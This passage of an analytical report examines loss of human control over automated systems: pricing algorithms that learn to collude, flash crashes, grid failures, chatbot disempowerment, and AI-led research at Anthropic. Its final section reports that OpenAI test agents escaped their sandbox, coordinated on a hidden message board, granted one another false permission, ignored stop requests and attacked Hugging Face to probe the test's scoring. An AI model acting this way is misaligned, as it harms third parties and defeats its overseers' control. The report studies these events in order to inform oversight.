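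The researchers also tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. At 2%, one committed agent in a group of 48 changed the behaviour of all the others. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents.

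The group's move towards M resembles the boulder in the valley more than the thermostat, although it looks like self-direction because nobody chose M. The model's responses make M easier to settle into and harder to leave, and Ashery and colleagues describe M as having the larger and deeper "basin of attraction". There is no sign that the agents acted specifically to restore M after a disturbance. The choice of letter also made no difference to anyone, since the researchers rewarded matching on any letter. A convention about how to treat job applicants would matter much more, but the experiment didn't include one.

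### How pricing programs learn to punish

The booksellers' programs pushed a price up without ever holding it steady. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied programs that do hold a price steady and bring it back after a disturbance.

In their simplest market, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Both set a price at the same time, and buyers choose one product, the other, or neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1's share of the potential buyers is

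e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Suppose there are 1,000 potential buyers. If both firms charge 1.47, each earns about 222. This is the competitive price, at which neither firm can gain in the current period by changing its own price. If both charge 1.92, roughly what a monopolist owning both firms would charge, each earns about 337. But if one firm then cuts its price to 1.65, it earns about 410 in that period and its rival earns 197. The temptation to undercut normally makes high prices hard to sustain.

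Each firm sets its price with a program that uses Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for each combination of the two firms' previous prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it may charge. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price after those previous prices. The program has no information about demand or the other firm's methods.

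After each period, it updates the cell it has just used. In the version that the researchers examined most closely, the rule is

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

For example, if the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The 0.95 is the weight the program gives to the next period's profits relative to the current period's.

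The programs start by choosing prices at random and increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. About two thirds of their choices are still random after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million.

Punishment can develop even though the code contains no instruction to punish or cooperate, because each row records the rival's last price, which lets a program respond differently to low and high prices. Suppose one program cuts its price and the other responds with a low price. The first program is then in a row with low estimates, so the update rule lowers its estimate for the price cut. If this happens often enough, the estimate for cutting falls below the estimate for keeping the price high, and the program stops cutting.

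Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit at competitive prices and πᴹ the profit at monopoly prices. Across their range of settings Δ was between 70% and 90%. It averaged 85% in the 1,000 simulations they studied in detail, which corresponds to about 320 per firm in the example above.

Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish, came close to the competitive outcome, which suggests that the high prices didn't just come from a failure to learn. When the researchers reduced the weight on future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the limited set of prices available to the programs.

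In the most informative test, the researchers waited until prices had settled, made one program charge less for a single period, and then let it choose freely again. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. This response made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

When one program cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs charged about 1.55 in the next period before their prices climbed back. Small cuts like this are the best evidence that the programs did more than drift back to their original prices, because prices that were only drifting back would not be expected to fall further first.

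Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the programs in a market where they couldn't perfectly observe their rivals' behaviour. The programs still learned to collude, but a chance drop in demand could set off a price war, just as cheating by a rival could.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is slow. With mid-range settings, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train them in simulations beforehand, but what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered fairly quickly to just below its old level.

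Language models avoid most of this delay because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a nearly identical market but had GPT-4 set the prices for each firm. The model received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The two agents could communicate only through their prices.

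Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment, even aggressively, and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were substantially higher with the first, which also led to profits close to a monopolist's.

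To test whether worries about price wars contributed, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was higher than in the original run by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

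The evidence for punishment is weaker here than for Q-learning. With the first version of the instructions, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. With the second version, the figure was about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues reasonably call this consistent with rewards and punishments. But their main analysis uses prices as they happened to move, without the forced cut that made the earlier result so convincing.

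Fish and colleagues report similarly high prices in further tests with noisy demand, unequal firms, different pricing agents in the same market, and the newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) extends the idea to a market where firms choose quantities of several goods, and there the agents divided the market among themselves. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that LLMs need no costly training for each market, which makes them plausible candidates for real use.

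### Who chose the price?

The Q-learning programs are the closest thing in these experiments to a centre of control that nobody designed. They detect a price cut, respond to it and restore the old price. No person chose the price of 1.78, and a different pair of programs might settle on another.

The programs still fail the target test, because high prices serve the goal the researchers gave them. A firm that told its program to maximise profit would welcome the result, even if nobody there knew how the program achieved it. Buyers, and perhaps the competition authority, lose control to the firms.

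Fish and colleagues found one result that fits this explanation less well. With the first version of the instructions, GPT-4 sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. This hurts buyers and earns the firms less than they could make together, so it is hard to say who would want it. But the agents may have set the price too high by mistake. To show that they were holding it there, the researchers would have to force the price down to the monopoly level and see whether the agents raised it again, and kept raising it after their owners told them not to.

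The experimenters could also change the outcome at will by removing the programs' memory, reducing the weight on the future or rewriting a few lines of the prompt. Real authorities have less access, but they still have some power. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a court could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it can't do with a human manager. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

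Policing the instructions looks less promising, because harmless-sounding phrases made a large difference to prices. Asking the model is even less promising, because GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

### From the laboratory to societies

A closed experiment can exaggerate how stable a pattern is. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra firm enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable. This hindered collusion more than any other change they tried. Adding permanent competitors hindered it less, with a profit gain of 64% for three firms and 56% for four. Real markets also have new products, changing costs and customers who complain, and the researchers didn't test several of these complications together.

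Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention, but Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from real cases that range from 0.3% to 40%. For language models, the laboratory figure itself ranged from 2% to 67%, which is too wide a range to predict how many agents it would take to change a convention on a social network. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' experiments also met at random and all ran on the same model, whereas real users mostly deal with people they know, and agents from different companies may respond differently to the same history.

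The short duration of these experiments is the hardest limitation to fix. The colouring game lasted five minutes, and only five people in turn worked on each wheel. Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, would take years, during which people might become dependent on the machines or organise against them, and a brief experiment can't capture either possibility.

These experiments also leave out institutions. None gave a participant the power to notice a bad outcome and change the rules, so they cannot show whether a real regulator would do so in time. Even a simulated cartel that lasts for a million periods has not been tested against an investigation. That evidence has to come from markets where the software, customers and authorities are all real, such as petrol markets where stations use pricing programs.

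## Observations of automated markets and power grids

Markets and power grids have owners, customers and regulators, but sometimes change faster than any of them can act. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is unusually well documented because US regulators had a record of every trade in the market where it began.

### A five-second pause

The main account of the 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

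Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that set the rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, made partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

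High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began to resell, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These resales increased the trading volume, and the fund company's program sold faster when volume rose. For example, if traders reselling the same contracts to one another raise volume from 10,000 to 30,000 a minute, such a program increases its sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, even though there are no new buyers.

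By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

During the Flash Crash, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini without anyone at the exchange deciding to do so at that moment. According to Duffy (2010), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of CME, the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second just before the pause. No supervisor could have reacted in time. The exchange had set the conditions for a pause beforehand, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price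 drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The software pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, which was a little over half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

The pause may have caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) credited it with the rally, but an exchange has an interest in saying that its safeguards work. The regulators also thought that the pause gave people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. The timing fits, though buyers might have returned a few seconds later anyway. The recovery was incomplete at first. According to FIA, a futures industry body, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

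Individual shares offer a rough comparison with the E-mini, since its trading pause did not cover them. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that stopped trading after a sharp price move, so that staff could check what was happening. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. A few sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breakers, which were supposed to halt all share trading after a very large fall, were not triggered. Most prices returned to normal by about 3 p.m., once people had checked their data and come back to the market. That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m.

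Demetis and Lee treat the Flash Crash as a case of technology using people, but Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis of trading records suggests a more ordinary explanation. From over 15,000 accounts, they identified 16 high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. They then estimated how these traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, and found no significant change in this relationship while prices fell during the crash. Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or earlier, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

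High-frequency traders' programs behaved as they did every day, but market conditions had made that behavior dangerous. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The crash was a real loss of control, but it shows no sign that the market was defending a target. The price fell until buyers disappeared, and it recovered when they came back.

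### Crashes that nobody sees

Many smaller crashes and upward spikes in share prices are over before a person could notice them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 of them in US shares between 2006 and 2011, or a dozen or more per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds.

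In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) reported that the sizes of sudden price crashes and spikes followed a different statistical pattern at very short durations. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster takes to realise that her king is in checkmate. They interpret the change as a transition to an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

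Their explanation is crowding, in which many traders use the same strategy and so buy or sell together. In their model, N traders look at the last m price movements and have 2^(m+1) distinct strategies for acting on them. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so 500 traders will seldom crowd into the same one. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little memory. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the same 500 traders average about 31 per strategy. Price swings grow roughly with the square root of N without crowding and with N itself with crowding, so four times as many traders would make the swings four times as large instead of twice as large.

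The model fits the data, but Johnson and colleagues did not know who had placed the orders, and they acknowledge that they may need that information to distinguish their explanation from others. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues looked for a simpler cause in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018). They found 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%. In over 40% of all events, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% criterion. A person can place one large order, so an event that lasts a few milliseconds doesn't have to involve machines reacting to one another.

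Their records gave times only to the nearest second, a serious weakness in a study of events that last milliseconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr repeated the work in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), using much finer timing for 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, and again single jumps in the quoted price often accounted for much of the movement. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, which suggests that the market was already thin. If so, it would matter little whether a person or a program placed the order that set off the event.

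The higher count for 2021 is poor evidence of a growing machine phase. On 28 January that year, 444 of the events occurred in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when investors who have bet against a share rush to buy it back. Without those events, the 2021 total would still be nearly twice the 2014 total, but the two counts cover different lists of companies.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame the market's rules for these crashes. US regulation protects only the best price on each exchange, so an aggressive order can go on to trade at the worse prices behind it. If they are right, the speed of the crashes comes from machines, but the market's vulnerability to them comes partly from a rule that regulators can amend.

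Prices also do not behave as though something were restoring them. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost completely reversed after one trade, but around 30% had reversed by less than a fifth many trades later.

### Circuit breakers

After the Flash Crash, regulators extended the idea of the CME pause to individual shares. From June 2010, US exchanges stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In 2013 they began to replace this rule with "limit up–limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving band and so can prevent a bad trade rather than pause trading after it. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes, and wider near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

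The market-wide breakers also changed, and now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The halts worked as designed, but on 16 March the index still finished about 12% down. This isn't necessarily a failure, because investors had learned something terrible about the economy and regulators were not trying to keep share prices high. If the goal is to give people time to think, the halts probably achieved it. It is hard to say how much better or worse the market would have done without them.

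On 24 August 2015 the limits on individual shares performed badly. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, many in the first part of the morning. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because traders couldn't price a fund while those shares were halted. Regulators later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

A circuit breaker can also cause the rush it was meant to prevent. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, because traders want to sell before trading stops. This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. The country's new breaker closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator abandoned it that evening.

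Limits set in advance can work at machine speed, but their designers have to guess what kind of trouble will arise. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee praise the five-second pause's performance on 6 May but warn that five seconds could be too short after major news.

### Petrol prices in Germany

A price crash attracts attention. If pricing programs slowly learned to keep prices high, as they did in simulations, customers might never notice.

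In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for this effect at German petrol stations. Stations must report their price changes to the competition authority, so researchers can follow almost every petrol price in the country. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the records don't show which stations bought it. The researchers inferred this from sudden, lasting changes in how often a station altered its price, how large the alterations were and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if it changed abruptly in at least two of these ways within a short period.

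Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a manager who expects demand to grow might both buy the software and raise prices. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand. Head office influences the decision, presumably for reasons that have little to do with local conditions at any one station.

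Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting. In areas with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted. That rise took about a year to appear, and the 2020 working paper put it at 28%.

Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain this, because it should also help a station with no competitors. The delay is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, but it might also reflect managers learning how to use them. Assad and colleagues could not inspect the code or force one station to cut its price and watch the other respond, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulations. The true effect could also be quite different if they misclassified many stations. The study is good evidence that software weakened competition in these markets, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

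As in the simulations, the owners gained and the buyers lost out. The competition authority had lost some control over the market, even though it could watch it almost minute by minute.

An authority can intervene without understanding the software. Since 2011 Austria has let petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. Such a rule slows the return to high prices after a price war. But a program can still cut prices immediately to punish a rival's cut, so the rule may be less effective against this kind of collusion than it appears.

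### What the law can reach

Competition law usually depends on finding an agreement, so it is awkward to apply when two programs reach high prices by responding to each other and nobody has agreed to anything.

The main American cases have therefore concerned software that competitors share. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of using confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. It could train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data were at least a year old. It would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor and redesign features that made rents more likely to rise than fall.

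Two states went further in October 2025. New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. California passed a broader law, in force since January 2026, on "common pricing algorithms". These are methods used by two or more businesses that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement, or coercing another business to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get such cases past the first stage.

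In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against customers of Las Vegas hotels who had sued over shared pricing software. Each hotel had bought the software separately and could ignore its recommendations. The court held that buying the same product wasn't by itself an illegal restraint on competition.

These measures change which data a program may use and who is responsible for the result, which is more promising than trying to supervise each price. They do not cover cases where two firms run separate programs that learn from public prices, as in the simulations. It is too early to know whether the measures have lowered rents. Rents also depend on how many homes builders complete, so any decline would have to be compared with rents in similar cities elsewhere.

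### Turning a grid off

Haff argues that people can unplug a refrigerator but can only briefly shut down the grid that powers it. Since 2019, California's utilities have tested part of this claim on a large scale.

In November 2018 a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The following October, when forecasters predicted strong, dry winds, PG&E shut off power to more than 700,000 customer accounts, and later that month to more than 900,000. An account often covers a whole household, so each shutoff affected about two million people. The state's regulator allowed such shutoffs as a last resort.

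PG&E opened the switches, and the lines stayed dead until the wind dropped and crews had inspected them for damage. No automatic process prevented the shutoffs or restored power against the company's wishes. All the resistance came from people. Customers, mayors and the governor objected, and the regulator later fined PG&E $106 million for failures in how it handled the shutoffs, including its warnings to customers.

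Turning off a power grid is easier than living without it, and people who objected to the shutoff had good reasons. Those who relied on electric medical equipment had to find another power supply or leave home. In Marin County, north of San Francisco, more than half of the mobile phone sites stopped working, so some residents without power also could not call for help.

It is less clear whether the shutoffs prevented fires, because nobody can observe the fires that didn't start. On 23 October 2019, however, PG&E cut power to local lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line on. State investigators later found that PG&E's transmission equipment had caused the Kincade Fire there that night. The company could have turned that line off too, but it misjudged which lines were dangerous.

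PG&E has since added switches that let it isolate smaller areas, along with more weather stations. These additions change how the grid works while most customers still have power.

### When a grid turns itself off

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. The grid did not prevent the blackout or restore power without human intervention.

The European network of grid operators set up an expert panel to investigate the blackout. According to the panel's factual report of October 2025, the trouble began about half an hour before the blackout, when power and voltage started to swing back and forth across the network. Spanish operators responded by connecting more lines and changing the flow of electricity to France. The swings died down, but these measures also tended to raise the voltage.

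Just after 12:32 p.m. the voltage began to climb, and power plants started to disconnect. Many had equipment that cut them off automatically at high voltage to prevent damage. As plants disconnected, the network lost some of its ability to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The collapse was over by 12:33:30. The operators, who had controlled the swings half an hour earlier, had no time to intervene.

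The grid had an automatic defence against power shortages. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. This equipment worked, but the original problem was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to make worse. In Ashby's terms, the system responded quickly but lacked a response that matched the disturbance.

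Another automatic limit worked much better. As the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, protective equipment cut the connections to France. A small part of south-western France briefly lost power, but the rest of the continent was largely unaffected.

Engineers then restored the network by starting hydroelectric plants that can run without an outside supply, importing electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnecting one area after another. Portugal's transmission grid was working again shortly after midnight, and Spain's by about 4 a.m. In June 2025 Spain's regulator approved rules allowing wind and solar plants to help control voltage actively, which most had not been doing.

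The blackout counts against Haff's description of a self-maintaining grid more clearly than the California shutoffs do. Each plant's equipment protected that plant, and the combined effect cut off the supply. Recovery depended on people who wanted the power back and knew how to restore it.

Texas has intervened more gradually. A 2025 state law requires new, very large electricity users, such as data centres, to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. In August 2026 Texas paused the connection of data centres. A pause on connections takes nothing away from existing customers, and it comes when an institution has the most leverage, before others depend on the new load.

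Two months is too short to tell whether the pause will change much. The pause would be a weak intervention if developers waited it out or built their own gas-fired plants beside the data centres. If Texas lifted the pause under pressure from those developers, that would show the influence of companies with a lot of money at stake rather than technology directing itself.

### Control before the event

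By the intervention test, institutions did best in these cases when they had decided in advance what to do. In the last half second before the E-mini pause, human control consisted entirely of a threshold the exchange had already chosen. The connections between Spain and France also depended on preset limits, because nobody could have decided in time to save the rest of Europe by hand. Such limits are still a form of human control, as a thermostat is, but they cover only the dangers their designers foresaw. Spain's automatic defence acted quickly but could not stop the collapse.

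Slower action sometimes worked because the damage was reversible. When shares sold for a penny, exchanges could cancel the sales that evening. A regulator can't undo a wildfire or the hours a patient spent without a ventilator, and a driver who overpaid for petrol for a year will rarely get a refund. An institution that has to wait for proof of harm is therefore much better placed in a stock market than on a grid, even if both fail equally fast.

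The resistance test gives a more consistent result. Buyers brought share prices back up, engineers restored the grids, and in Germany the firms that ran the pricing software had a strong incentive to keep it. Automatic equipment helped in some of these recoveries and did harm in others, but it never restored a system that the people involved wanted to leave off. That situation has hardly arisen, though, because in each case almost everyone wanted the market open or the power on.

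## Observations of AI systems and the institutions that oversee them

Unlike circuit breakers and pricing programs, which each do one job, a chatbot will attempt almost any task someone can describe, including deciding what that person should do next. Researchers can therefore look for loss of control in single conversations as well as in whole markets.

### Handing over decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. One of the other two, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

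They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, talk them out of caring about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars is as empowered as before.

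A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A severe rating might mean that Claude had confirmed a delusion, or that the user was handing over decisions in many parts of life.

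| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Milder cases were more common, and rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

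Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships as a result, and most of them kept believing in the conspiracies. Users had generally asked Claude for the verdict or script it gave them.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of regretting their actions, but above average when users had come to believe something false. This supports Hendrycks's point that customers can select only for what they can see. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone would reward pleasant falsehoods.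 Anthropic's preference model, a program that scores replies during training, neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies in a test with 360 invented prompts.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

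None of these rates measures how many people are affected. If everyone had 500 conversations a year, the average user would have 0.38 with severe potential to distort beliefs. If these fell at random, about 32% of users would have at least one a year. If each affected user had 50 such conversations a year, under 1% of users would be affected. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users across conversations, so their data fit either case.

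The study also has no comparison group. People take bad advice from friends and horoscopes too, and some of Claude's users might have decided no better alone. The study covers only one company's product, and it is even weaker evidence about societies, since a country whose citizens rely on chatbots in their personal lives could still close a power station. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to gradual disempowerment, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less and less. The conjecture is reasonable, but they did not test it.

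### How much of its research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own work it has delegated to Claude. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it carries the work forward under human supervision. Supervisors may still be able to reject or stop the work, so the figure measures delegation, which can increase without humans losing control.

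Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index makes the product it sells look impressive. Anthropic also warns the public about the speed of AI development, and a steep curve makes that warning more dramatic. Both interests are reasons to want someone else to repeat the measurement, though they don't show that the number is wrong.

The share of projects led by AI can also rise without people giving any up. For example, an AI system might lead one of a laboratory's 100 projects. If the staff keep their 99 and let the system add 34 cheap experiments that nobody would previously have bothered with, its share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134). To distinguish this from AI replacing human leaders, an outsider needs to know how many projects each leads, as well as the share.

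Other evidence does suggest that the underlying ability has grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, though reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result is worth having.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside the company. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the total gain. If a 100-hour project takes 80 hours of writing code and 20 of reviewing it, AI that writes ten times as fast cuts the project to 28 hours, 71% of it review. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would still take 20 hours.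 The company then gains most by speeding up review, and the obvious way to do that is to let AI review the code too.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers several futures and places itself on a path where AI does more of the work but people keep "directional control". The index isn't enough to confirm this. It would help to know how often supervisors overruled Claude and how often they turned out to be right. If they almost never overruled it, Claude may have been excellent, or the supervisors may have stopped reading its work.

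### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone, without access to the internet.

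Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck discovered they could leave notes for one another on a shared server. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

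Nobody had assigned the agents their roles. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents developed conventions for pausing or vetoing an action. A few acted as recruiters, seeking out agents with little budget left and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information.

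The agents were often disorderly, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to stop. One held back because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted permission that it had no right to give. Some agents called the activity unethical and left, but METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them soon took part.

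METR concluded that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, although early reports had described it as an attempt to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data without doing the task. But they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had got the data, so they looked for clues in Hugging Face's files. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI notes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

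### How long it took to notice

The first note OpenAI has traced dates from 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a security problem in early July didn't know what these findings meant. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing. Agents had a new board by 8 July, and the main attack began on 11 July.

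Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company detected it with its own AI-based monitoring, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Safety limits meant to hinder attackers also hindered this analysis on the leading commercial models, so Hugging Face finished it with an openly available model on its own computers.

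Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. An alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began and 68 days after the first note. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

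Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning as they work, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after learning how the attack worked.

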